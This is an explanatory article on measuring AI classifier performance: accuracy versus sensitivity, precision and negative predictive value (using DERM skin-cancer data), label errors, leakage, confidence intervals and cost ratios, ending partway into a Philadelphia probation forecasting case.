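# Accuracy, error rates and weighted error costs as performance measures for safe AI systems

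## What accuracy and error rate measure

Accuracy is the share of cases that an AI system gets right, and error rate is the share it gets wrong, so the two add up to 100%. Both measure the performance of classifiers, which are systems that sort cases into categories, for example by deciding whether a mole is a melanoma or whether a card payment is fraudulent. Accuracy is the most widely used measure for classifiers with two possible answers, according to *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025). It is simple to compute and explain, but it counts all mistakes equally, so a missed cancer counts as much as a needless follow-up appointment.

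DERM, a system that assesses photographs of moles and other skin lesions, shows how much can depend on the word "accuracy". In early 2025 it won European approval to clear patients with no doctor checking its work. The maker's announcement, Skin Analytics' *DERM makes medical history as world's first autonomous skin cancer detection system*, credits it with "a 99.8% accuracy rate in ruling out cancer", compared with 98.9% for dermatologists. By March the figure had appeared in a headline, Associated Press' *AI skin cancer detection app claims 99.8% accuracy rate* (2025).

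Melanoma, the skin cancer that does most harm when doctors miss it, is very rare in the general population. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) use the 99.8% figure as the opening example in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, a paper about the broader sense that the EU's AI Act gives to "accuracy". They point out that a program that answered "no melanoma" to every photograph could score about as well across the whole population without ever finding a melanoma. Nobody can therefore tell from an accuracy of 99.8% alone whether a system is excellent or useless.

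DERM is not useless, as it happens, and its 99.8% is not an accuracy either. The counts behind the figure are public.

### The four outcomes

Call a case positive if it has the condition that the system looks for, and negative if it lacks it. (Doctors often say that a patient "tests positive". Here the word describes the patient's real state, and the system's verdict is that it flags the case or doesn't.) Every decision then falls into one of four boxes. NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024) gives the counts for 33,693 lesions that DERM assessed between April 2022 and January 2024, with melanoma as the condition:

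| | System flags the case | System does not flag the case |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive** (melanoma) | True positive: 776 | False negative, or miss: 59 |
| **Negative** (not melanoma) | False positive: 5,973 | True negative: 26,885 |

The usual measures are all ratios of four numbers: true positives (TP), false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true negatives (TN).

| Measure | Formula | Meaning | DERM, for melanoma |
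|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | Share of decisions that are correct | 82.1% |
| Error rate | (FP + FN) / all cases | Share of decisions that are wrong | 17.9% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of positives that the system flags | 92.9% |
| Miss rate | FN / (TP + FN) | Share of positives that it does not flag | 7.1% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | Share of negatives that it does not flag | 81.8% |
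| False positive rate | FP / (TN + FP) | Share of negatives that it flags | 18.2% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged cases that are positive | 11.5% |
| Prevalence | (TP + FN) / all cases | Share of all cases that are positive | 2.5% |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | Share of unflagged cases that are negative | 99.8% |

NHS England reports the sensitivity, specificity, prevalence and negative predictive value, and the other values follow from its counts.

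The advertised 99.8% matches the last row. DERM marked 26,944 lesions as "not melanoma" and was right about 26,885 of them. Skin Analytics correctly calls this figure the negative predictive value in another notice, *AI Shown to Outperform Human Experts for Skin Cancer Detection*. The announcement also wrongly refers to "cancer", which includes several other diseases, when NHS England measured how well DERM rules out melanoma. McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, who all have ties to the manufacturer, now report a negative predictive value of 99.5% for all skin cancers and 99.9% for melanoma in *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, using data from December 2023 to November 2025.

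DERM's accuracy on the NHS data, in the ordinary sense of the word, was 82.1%. A program that cleared every lesion would have had an accuracy and a negative predictive value of 97.5%, because 97.5% of the lesions were not melanomas. DERM's negative predictive value of 99.8% is a worthwhile improvement on that. About 1 in 460 of the lesions DERM cleared was a melanoma, compared with about 1 in 40 if every lesion were cleared.

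The 82.1% should not count against DERM. NHS England wants the system to send patients with harmless lesions home, so the natural concern is whether a patient sent home has melanoma, and negative predictive value addresses that. The counts also slightly understate DERM's performance. In 19 of the 59 misses, DERM classified the melanoma as another type of suspicious lesion and so still referred it to a dermatologist. And a lesion that DERM marked as melanoma counts as a false positive even if it was a different cancer.

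All of these measures depend on what counts as a positive. NICE, the body that advises the NHS on treatments and devices, looked at studies of DERM that counted any skin cancer as a positive. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) gives specificities from 45.0% to 73.4% in those studies, compared with 81.8% for melanoma alone.

### How a useless system comes first

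In an invented example, a health service screens 100,000 people for a cancer that 1% of them have, so there are 1,000 positives and 99,000 negatives. It can buy system A, which has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, buy system B, which has 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, or buy neither and flag nobody.

| | Flag nobody | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 0 | 800 | 950 |
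| Misses | 1,000 | 200 | 50 |
| False positives | 0 | 1,980 | 9,900 |
| True negatives | 99,000 | 97,020 | 89,100 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 97.82% | 90.05% |
| Error rate | 1.0% | 2.18% | 9.95% |
| Precision | undefined | 28.8% | 8.8% |

Flagging nobody has the highest accuracy, followed by A and then B, but ranking them by cancers found reverses the order. Machine-learning researchers call this the accuracy paradox, and *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the field's common pitfalls.

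There is no error in the arithmetic. The number of true positives is the sensitivity times the number of positives, and the number of true negatives is the specificity times the number of negatives. Add the two, divide by all cases, and the result is:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

So accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by prevalence. For system A, it is 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9782, with sensitivity getting 1% of the weight. Moving from A to B raises sensitivity by 15 percentage points, which adds 0.15 points to accuracy, but lowers specificity by 8 points, which subtracts 7.92. If a system went from finding no cancers to finding all of them, with no change in specificity, its accuracy would rise by only one point.

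The NICE studies show that accuracy is very close to specificity when positives are rare. In one study, DERM had a sensitivity of 96.0% and a specificity of 45.0%; in another, it had 94.0% and 73.3%. About 6% of urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer turn out to be cancer. At that prevalence, DERM's accuracy would be 48% with the first pair of figures and 75% with the second, although the share of cancers found is nearly the same. A system that flagged nobody would have an accuracy of 94%.

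A system is more accurate than flagging nobody only if its precision is above 50%. Flagging nobody gets every negative right and every positive wrong. A system that flags people corrects one of those errors with each true positive and adds a new one with each false positive, so its accuracy is higher only if it has more true positives than false positives. System A, system B and DERM all fall below this threshold. However, system A's precision of 28.8% means that doctors who follow up the people it flags will find one cancer for every three or four people they examine, a result many health services would welcome.

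Precision is also the number to check when someone quotes a low false positive rate. A's false positive rate is only 2%, but 71% of the people it flags don't have the cancer, because 2% of the 99,000 people without the cancer (1,980) is more than 80% of the 1,000 people with it (800).

The paradox arises partly from prevalence and partly because accuracy gives both kinds of error the same weight. *A Consequentialist Critique* makes this assumption explicit. If each false positive and each miss counts as a loss of half a unit, accuracy is one minus twice the average loss over all cases. The paper also observes that a criminal court that aimed for the highest accuracy in sentencing would be treating a wrongful imprisonment as no worse than a wrongful release, which most legal and ethical traditions reject. Safety depends on how much harm the errors do as well as on how many there are. System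 A makes more than twice as many errors as flagging nobody does, but it is still safer if one missed cancer is worse than about two and a half false positives.

*Optimal Decision Theory for Diagnostic Testing*, a paper on antibody tests for the virus that causes COVID-19, puts accuracy first because correct classification matters most to patients, and treats sensitivity and specificity only as components of it. The paper notes that a test can have exceptional sensitivity and still be wrong half the time if the condition is rare. Sensitivity alone can indeed mislead, since a system that flagged all 100,000 people would have a sensitivity of 100%, yet 99,000 of its decisions would be wrong. But the argument for accuracy holds only if patients mind false positives and false negatives about equally, which may be roughly true for an antibody test but is hard to believe for a cancer test.

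### When plain accuracy is a sound measure

Accuracy is reasonable to report under two conditions. The first is that the two kinds of error do about the same harm. For example, when a program sorts incoming letters between two departments of a company, a letter in the wrong tray takes a few minutes to put right, whichever tray it is. If the errors are equally bad, the system with the fewest errors is the best one, even when one class is rare, so the accuracy paradox does not arise. If a missed cancer did no more harm than a false positive, the health service would be right to flag nobody when that produced the fewest errors.

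The second condition is that positives are as common in the test data as they will be in use. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) lists this among the assumptions behind an accuracy figure. Developers often break the condition on purpose, because positives are scarce and a test set with only a handful of them is a poor test. Suppose developers test the two screening systems on 1,000 people with the cancer and 1,000 without it. A is now 89.0% accurate and B is 92.5% accurate, while the accuracy of flagging nobody drops to 50%. The ranking has reversed, although neither system has changed. B is more accurate than A only when positives make up more than about 35% of the cases.

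*Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* (Grunau and Linn, 2018) distinguishes a test's overall accuracy in screening the general population from its overall accuracy in diagnosing individual patients in a clinic. Patients usually come to a clinic because someone already suspects a disease, so prevalence is higher there, and the same test can have quite different accuracies in the two settings.

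Negative predictive value also depends on prevalence, which affects the comparison between DERM and dermatologists. NHS England pooled 27 sets of results on how well dermatologists rule out melanoma. In one of them, Gilmore's from 2010, 36 of the 69 lesions were melanomas. The dermatologist's assessment missed only 2 of them, but the negative predictive value was just 88.9%. With the same sensitivity and specificity at DERM's prevalence of 2.5%, it would have been 99.7%. NHS England therefore compared DERM with the two face-to-face studies in which melanoma was about equally rare, which gave the dermatologists' figure of 98.9%. Across all 19 face-to-face studies, with an average prevalence of 8.1%, their figure was 98.0%. The matched comparison is fairer, but it rests on only 1,714 lesions.

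One common fix is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. It equals the accuracy a system would have if half of all cases were positive. In the screening example, it is 89.0% for A, 92.5% for B and 50% for flagging nobody. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it for choosing AI judges, which are models that developers use to label the behaviour of other models, on the grounds that a judge's score should not depend on the mix of cases in the hand-labelled test set or on which class is called positive.

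Those are good reasons for that purpose, but they settle less about safety than they seem to. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that a measure that balances the classes still leaves the relative harm of the two errors to be judged. In the screening example, one miss lowers sensitivity by 1/1,000 and one false positive lowers specificity by 1/99,000, so balanced accuracy counts a miss as heavily as 99 false positives. That may be about right for some cancers, but the ratio comes from the prevalence. If the disease were ten times as common, the ratio would be 9, even though a missed cancer would harm a patient just as much.

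### More than two classes

When a system chooses among several classes, the table of outcomes has a row and a column for each class, with the correct decisions along its diagonal. Accuracy is still the share of all decisions that are correct. It is also still an average of the share of each class that the system gets right, weighted by how common the class is, so common classes dominate it. Liu and colleagues warn that common classes also dominate micro-averages, which pool the decisions from all classes before dividing. A macro-average scores each class first and then weights the classes equally, so a poor result on a rare class shows up in the overall score.

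The number of possible mistakes grows quickly with the number of classes. Nine kinds of skin lesion allow 72 different mistakes, and confusing two harmless spots lowers accuracy as much as mistaking a melanoma for a mole. Merging the classes can also change which performer ranks best. Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) describes a comparison across nine categories. Dermatologists with more than ten years' experience picked the right category in 74.2% of cases, against an average of 65.9% for all the physicians, and PanDerm, an AI model working from images alone, did about as well as a mid-career doctor. When the task was only to separate benign from malignant lesions, PanDerm had the best balanced accuracy of all, at 0.82. Its specificity was 94%, so its sensitivity must have been about 70%, meaning it missed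 roughly three in ten malignant lesions. The clinicians had accepted more false positives in order to miss fewer cancers.

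## Measuring error rates on a test set

The counts behind all of these measures come from a test. Testers run the system on cases whose true condition they already know, compare its output with the truth and tally the four outcomes. Misleading figures usually result from earlier steps: how the testers defined an error, established the truth, chose the cases or set up the system.

### Deciding what counts as an error

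Testers have to decide how to count results even when a system only flags or clears people. If a patient has two tumours and the system flags only one, testers who count patients record a success, while testers who count tumours record a success and a miss. Testers also need a rule for scans that are too blurred to process, since leaving those out removes some of the hardest cases. It helps to settle these rules before anyone sees the results, because afterwards people tend to find whichever rule gives the better score more reasonable.

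The error rate for written answers depends heavily on what counts as an error. Several groups tested how chatbots answered voters' questions before the US midterm elections of November 2026. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, reports that 29% of the answers to general questions in English had some flaw, but only 12% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate. Most of the other flawed answers were correct but left out something useful, such as a deadline. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error, while 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The two studies asked different questions, so the 12% and 36% are not comparable. Within each study, though, the broader definition of error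 gives a rate about two and a half times as high for the same answers.

Automatic scoring can count acceptable answers as errors. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) rechecked answers that the scoring programs for several visual question-answering benchmarks had rejected. On ST-VQA, between 28% and 48% of the rejected answers were acceptable, and accepting them raised the models' scores by 7.5 to 10.8 percentage points. On ChartQA-Machine, at most 4% were acceptable. The ranking of the four models hardly changed on any benchmark. A crude scorer may therefore be good enough for picking the best of several models but still give a badly wrong error rate, which is what matters for safety.

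### Finding out the truth about each case

Testers record the truth about each case as a label, and labels can be wrong. Suppose that in the screening example the labellers mistakenly mark 0.5% of the negatives, or 495 people, as positive. A perfect system would flag the 1,000 real cancers but not the 495 mislabelled people, who would be counted as misses. Its measured sensitivity would be 1,000 out of 1,495, or 66.9%.

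System B has the same measured sensitivity on this test as a perfect system, 66.9%, because it flags 950 of the real cancers and, at its usual false positive rate of 10%, about 50 of the mislabelled people. Mislabelling 0.5% of the positives as negatives does almost no damage, because that is only five people, and five extra false positives make little difference among 99,000 negatives. When positives are rare, the positive labels are therefore the ones to check first.

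Widely used test sets can have many wrong labels. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has long been a standard test of image recognition, and two separate teams have relabelled its 50,000 validation images. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, reports that 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to one relabelling and 15.7% according to the other. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, went through all 400,000 pages of the standard test for programs that sort scanned documents and found about 10.5% of the labels wrong. The rate ran from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters, so wrong labels distort the measured error rate much more for some classes than others.

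Wrong labels are especially common among the cases that look hardest. Guo ran 66 image classifiers on ImageNet and found 1,892 images where every model disagreed with the label. Of those with a clear verdict from the relabelling, 61% had a wrong label, and only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no model could name. A benchmark that keeps only the cases models fail will therefore keep many bad labels too. For 32% of the images that ImageNet-Hard takes from ImageNet, none of the answers the benchmark accepts is correct. People can remove such cases afterwards. For ImageNet-A, annotators selected clear pictures of single objects, and a blind check of a sample put the share of wrong labels at 10%, no more than in ImageNet itself.

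Rechecking just the cases where the system and the label disagree can only improve the system's score, since it turns some errors into correct decisions and never the reverse. A fair audit also rechecks a random sample of the cases where they agree.

Language-model benchmarks also contain wrong labels, partly because their makers build new ones out of old ones. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. For each question, they compared how well two curves fit the results. In one, the chance of matching the official answer climbs to 100% as models get stronger, and in the other it falls to zero. If the falling curve fits better, the official answer is suspect. Among the 200 most suspect questions, 95% of those with a clear answer had a wrong label. For example, the official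 answer to a question on Japanese business etiquette was that women are expected to lead meetings. Some errors were copied from older benchmarks whose labels nobody had rechecked.

The 95% figure is based on the verdicts of other AI models, and such verdicts vary greatly between models. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited a test set of human judgements about which of two chatbot answers is better. One AI model confirmed 191 label errors, at least two of three models confirmed 118, and all three confirmed 38.

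Human experts disagree as well. A common measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) cites a study of 60 melanoma cases at three Spanish hospitals in which kappa averaged about 0.5. If two doctors each call half of all cases positive, a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on 75% of the cases. A majority vote hides the disagreement, because a two-to-one vote and a unanimous vote produce the same label.

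How much this matters depends on whether the labellers and the system make the same mistakes. Take the simplest case, in which their mistakes are unrelated. If a share q of the labels is right and the system's true accuracy is a, then

measured accuracy = a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

because a yes-or-no decision matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. With 90% of labels right, a perfect system scores 90%, and a system that is right 80% of the time scores 74%. With half of the labels right, every system scores 50%. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes the same point about medical tests: where experts disagree enough, the results may not separate an expert from someone who labels at random.

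Mistakes that the system shares with the test labels have the opposite effect and make it look more accurate than it is. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* concerns systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. Developers often train and test them on dentists' readings of X-rays, so the reported sensitivity is the chance that the system agrees with the reader. In one series of patients, readers saw only 55% of the disease that a three-dimensional scan revealed. A system that copied those readers perfectly would have a reported sensitivity of 100% but miss 45% of the disease. *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, a commentary on a study of the same name, objects that the study tied the labels even more closely to the system by taking the majority opinion as the truth and counting the output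 of the AI under test as one of the opinions.

The best remedy is a label from an independent source, such as a biopsy or the patient's health some years later. Where none exists, statistical corrections can help. *Ensemble‐based label adjudication (EBLA)* describes a method by Hui and Walter that uses two imperfect tests on two populations with different prevalence. This gives six independent frequencies, three per population, for six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences. The equations can therefore be solved without a perfect test, but only if the two tests make their mistakes independently, which is hard to verify. At the least, developers can follow the advice in *TRIAGE* to document how they obtained their labels and to recompute the results under other labelling assumptions.

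Biopsy results are also incomplete, because doctors rarely biopsy people who aren't suspected of having cancer. To count the cancers the system misses, testers must follow up some of the people it clears. System A clears 97,220 people, 200 of whom have the cancer, so a random sample of 1,000 of them would include about two people with the cancer.

### Choosing the cases

The most direct way to learn how a system will perform is to test it on a random sample of the people it will serve. This is expensive for rare conditions, because at 1% prevalence a sample of 10,000 people contains only about 100 positives. Testers often use an enriched test set instead, which has extra positives. The evenly split set of 2,000 people that reversed the ranking of systems A and B is an example.

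Enrichment leaves sensitivity and specificity intact, but testers have to recompute accuracy and precision for the prevalence in real use. For precision the formula is

precision = prevalence × sensitivity / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

On the enriched set, system A flags 800 people with the cancer and 20 without it, a precision of 97.6%. At 1% prevalence, the formula gives a precision of 28.8%. A seller who quoted 97.6% would be reporting the test result accurately but greatly overstating the precision to expect at 1% prevalence.

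To measure sensitivity accurately, the extra positives have to resemble those the system will encounter in use. If they come from hospital records of cancers found because the patients had symptoms, many of the tumours will be larger and easier to detect than those in a screening programme, and the test will overstate the sensitivity. Differences in the camera, the clinic or the patients' age can have similar effects.

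The cases also have to be new to the system. Leakage of test set information into training lets a system score well through memorization. Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of the test pages in their document collection had a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages. The pages came from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, and 92% of them carried identification codes. A program given only the features of these codes put 69% of the pages in the right one of 16 categories, compared with about 6% for guessing. Removing the codes lowered one leading model's score by 11 percentage points. Models that work from the image alone scored up to 28 points lower on documents from other sources.

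The best published accuracy on this collection is 98.8%, but about 10.5% of its labels are wrong. A program that sorted every page correctly would score only about 89.5%, so a program must reproduce most of the labellers' mistakes to score 98.8%. Land and Bikel found a similar pattern in a reward model, a model that developers use to grade the answers of other models. It agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they had detected, compared with 38% for its peers. They suggest that it had been either trained on the test questions or tuned too heavily towards that kind of benchmark.

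Wrong labels and other handicaps can lower a model's score by more than leaks raise it, and the original score doesn't show which effect is larger. When Larson and Leach corrected all the defects together and retrained 13 models, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 2.9 points.

A common leak in medicine occurs when photographs of the same patient appear in both the training and the test data. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest dividing the data by patient instead of by image, which gives a better estimate of performance on new patients but makes it harder to balance image features across the two sets. A subtler leak occurs when developers try several decision thresholds (the score above which the system flags a case) on the test set and report the error rate of the one that did best. They need one set of cases for choosing the threshold and another for measuring the final error rate.

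### Testing the system that people will use

An error rate measures the whole process that turns a raw case into a final decision, and the AI model is only part of that process. For example, the document collection contains only images, so a model that works with text needs separate software to read the words. When Larson and Leach changed only that software and kept the same model, accuracy changed by 4.1 to 8.3 points. By comparison, successive generations of LayoutLM, a well-known family of document models, differ by less than one point.

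A person who acts on the output is also part of the system. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested radiologists with and without AI help. At least five of them contradicted the AI on 86 occasions, and they were right on 76. The AI's error rate would be a poor guide to the errors of radiologists who can overrule it.

A chatbot's surroundings include the website or app, the search tool behind it and the user's account. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) presents a test of seven services that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned before the midterms. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions to match what voters type. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated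 or inaccurate on a stated fact, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day. Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. The overall 13.9% is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate a voter would face when using any one of these three services.

Results also differed by language, which a test in English alone would have missed. In three states the researchers asked some questions in Spanish as well. Of the Spanish voting questions, 32% produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

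Researchers who need thousands of answers often send their questions through a developer interface, which lets a program submit them. But the public version of a chatbot may add its own instructions, filters and web search. In an article in the Las Vegas Sun, the organisers of a 2024 voting test say they reached five models through developer interfaces, and acknowledge that these don't always give the same answers as the public chatbots. About 50 experts took part, and half of the answers were rated inaccurate. The organisers defended their method by pointing out that many other services run on the same interfaces. The result is therefore relevant to those services, but it is weaker evidence about what someone sees on the chatbot's own website. Testers can strengthen that evidence by putting a sample of the same questions to both versions and comparing the error rates.

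Others use smaller tests to get realistic conditions. For States United's *AI and Elections*, researchers collected 402 answers in early 2026 from a free ChatGPT account, Google's AI in a private browsing session, and Google's AI in an account with a history of reading sceptical material about elections. The nonprofit's test had produced more than 150,000 answers by October.

### How far chance could have moved the result

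Suppose a test of system B includes 100 positives and the system finds 95 of them. With another 100 positives, it might have found 92 or 97. A 95% confidence interval accounts for this chance variation by giving a range, calculated with a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of tests. For 95 out of 100, the range is about 89% to 98%. If the true sensitivity were at the bottom of that range, the system would find 95 or more positives only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the top, the system would find 95 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

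The interval corresponds to a miss rate of about 2% to 11%, or about 16 to 113 missed cancers among the 1,000 in the screening example. Accuracy hides this uncertainty. A random sample with 100 positives has about 9,900 negatives, enough to measure B's specificity to within 0.6 of a percentage point. Accuracy depends almost entirely on specificity at this prevalence, so it looks just as precise, even though the miss rate is still very uncertain.

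A safety argument should use the cautious end of the interval. *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, gives the example of a neural network that recognises 470 of 480 road construction signs. The measured sensitivity is 98%, and the lower bound is 96% if the only uncertainty considered is that due to the size of the test set. The institute then subtracts another percentage point for uncertainty about how well the network's confidence scores match its real performance.

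A test without a single miss needs the same caution. If the true miss rate is m, and the cases are independent of one another, the chance of no misses in n positives is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

m ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − m) is very close to −m when m is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. To show that a miss rate is below 1%, a system must get through about 300 positives without a miss, and at 1% prevalence it takes about 30,000 random cases to find that many. Each miss makes the test longer:

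| Misses in the test | Upper bound on the miss rate | Positives needed to show a rate under 1% | Random cases needed at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,050 | 105,000 |

A system with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing the shortest of these tests, which requires no misses in 300 positives. Developers who expect their system to be only slightly better than the limit should plan for a much larger test.

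The formulas assume that cases are independent, but several photographs of one tumour are not. If 300 photographs show 100 tumours, three of each, and the system always gives the same verdict on all three, the test contains only 100 independent cases. With no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is then 3%, not 1%. Usually the verdicts agree only partly, and the bound is between 1% and 3%.

Bootstrapping can deal with this. A computer draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, at random and with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the error rate, repeats the process thousands of times and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results. If patients have several photographs each, it should draw patients at random and include all their photographs. The method also works for measures that have no simple formula. Guo used it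 to check whether correcting labels in ImageNet-Hard had changed the best model's accuracy. The estimated change was 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.2 to 2.2, so there may have been no real change.

Bootstrapping fails when the test has no misses, because every redrawn set also has none and the interval runs from zero to zero. The rule of three still gives a sensible upper bound in this case. Bootstrapping also can't account for kinds of patient who were never in the test set.

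Even a large test set can contain too few positives from a small group to measure that group's miss rate precisely. Suppose a system misses none of 300 positive patients, 30 of whom belong to an ethnic minority. The upper bound on the miss rate is 1% overall but about 10% for the minority. If only three of the 30 are also over 80, the bound for that combination is 63%, since a system that missed 63% of such patients would still catch all three about one time in twenty. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that stratified sampling, the usual method of balancing a test set, often gets the share of each characteristic right but distorts such combinations. Testers who want a useful error rate for a small group have to recruit extra positives from it, then weight each group by its real share of the positives when they calculate the overall miss rate.

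## Assigning costs to the two kinds of error

In the screening example, system A misses 20% of the cancers and flags 2% of the people without cancer, while system B misses 5% and flags 10%. To choose which system to buy, the health service also has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false positive. More testing would make the error rates more precise, but it wouldn't settle that question.

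### From four costs to one ratio

The usual starting point is a cost matrix, a table with a cost for each of the four outcomes. The costs need not be money. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives wasted time and the severity of an illness as alternatives. Suppose the health service in the screening example uses these invented figures, which combine its own spending with a sum for the harm to the patient:

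| | System flags the person | System does not flag the person |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive** (cancer) | True positive: £12,000 | Miss: £37,000 |
| **Negative** (no cancer) | False positive: £500 | True negative: £0 |

A true positive is expensive because the patient needs treatment. A false negative costs more because treatment starts later and works less well. A false positive costs £500 for a follow-up examination that finds nothing.

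Every person with cancer costs at least £12,000, whichever system the service buys, so the damage done by a miss is only the extra £25,000. Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, subtract the cost of the correct decision in the same way for any cost matrix. The cost ratio k then compares what is left:

k = (cost of a miss − cost of a true positive) / (cost of a false positive − cost of a true negative)

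k = (37,000 − 12,000) / (500 − 0) = 50

One miss is as bad as 50 false positives. This single number is enough to compare systems, as the total cost of the programme shows:

total cost = £12,000 × true positives + £37,000 × misses + £500 × false positives

There are 1,000 people with cancer, so the number of true positives is 1,000 minus the number of misses. Substituting that gives

total cost = £12,000,000 + £500 × (false positives + 50 × misses)

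The £12 million and the £500 in front of the bracket are the same for every system. Only the bracket differs, and k is the only cost in it.

Dividing £37,000 by £500 without first doing the subtraction gives a ratio of 74 instead of 50. In this example the mistake would change the decision, because A is slightly better than B at 50 but clearly worse at 74.

Elkan also says that in a sensible cost matrix, a miss must cost more than a true positive, and a false positive more than a true negative. If finding a disease early did nothing for the patient, a true positive would cost as much as a miss, and the best policy would be to flag nobody. A health service should therefore decide what it would do for the people it flags before it debates the value of k.

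Costs measured against the correct decision can misstate how much money one set of decisions makes compared with another. Elkan illustrates this with a data set on German loan applicants. Its cost matrix assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to a correct decision. Elkan calls this contradictory, because a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid. Suppose one bank makes one good loan and one bad loan, and refuses one good applicant and one bad one. It earns 1 on the good loan and loses 5 on the bad one, so it is down 4. Another bank makes four good loans and is up 4. The banks' results differ by 8, but the matrix gives them total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6.

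Elkan is right that the matrix can't serve as a profit account. But the missing 2 arises because the second bank had two more good applicants, not because of the quality of its decisions. If two systems assess the same applicants, Elkan's corrected accounting and the original matrix both give a k of 5 and rank the systems identically. The ratio can safely be used to compare systems on the same cases, but not to predict the budget of a bank or a health service.

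### Where the ratio comes from

One way to find k is to add up money and health outcomes, as in the table above. Lombardo and colleagues cite estimates from medicine, lending, bankruptcy prediction and cybersecurity, many of which assign very different costs to the two errors. The method makes every assumption visible, but it tends to leave out anything without a price. The £500 for a false positive covers the examination but not the weeks of worry before it. If the service valued that worry at £125, k would fall from 50 to 40. The cost of a miss is even harder to estimate, because it depends on how the same patient would have fared with an earlier diagnosis, which nobody can observe.

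Another way to assign the costs is to ask the people responsible how many false positives they would accept to avoid one miss. This can be done in an afternoon, without a research project, and it can account for harms that have no price. But few people have practice answering this question. They tend to give round numbers, and their answer depends on what they imagine will happen to the people the system flags. It helps to show them the error counts their answer would produce and then ask again.

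One can also infer k from decisions people already make. Suppose that doctors refer patients for cancer tests on their own judgement, and that among the least suspicious patients they still refer, 1 in 50 has cancer. The doctors are accepting 49 false positives to avoid one miss, so their k is about 49. The estimate should use only these borderline patients, because the whole group of referred patients includes many with obvious symptoms whom the doctors would have referred at almost any ratio. If 1 in 10 of all referred patients had cancer, using the whole group would give a k of 9, which is far too low.

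The inference holds only if the doctors judged the risks correctly and cared only about the patients. If they were also worried about lawsuits or waiting lists, the figure of 49 reflects those worries too, and a system built on it will reproduce their effect.

### Philadelphia: ten to one, then 2.6 to one

In 2005 Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department asked the University of Pennsylvania to help it forecast murder. The department supervised about 50,000 people. A typical officer had 150 to 200 of them and saw each about once a month, so the department wanted to pick out a small group for much closer attention. In *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009) counted a case as positive if prosecutors charged the person with homicide or attempted homicide within two years of the start of supervision, which happened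 in about 1 case in 100. Forecasting that nobody would face such a charge would have been about 99% accurate. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, did hardly any better and identified 1 of the 322 positives among the 30,000 cases used to build the model.

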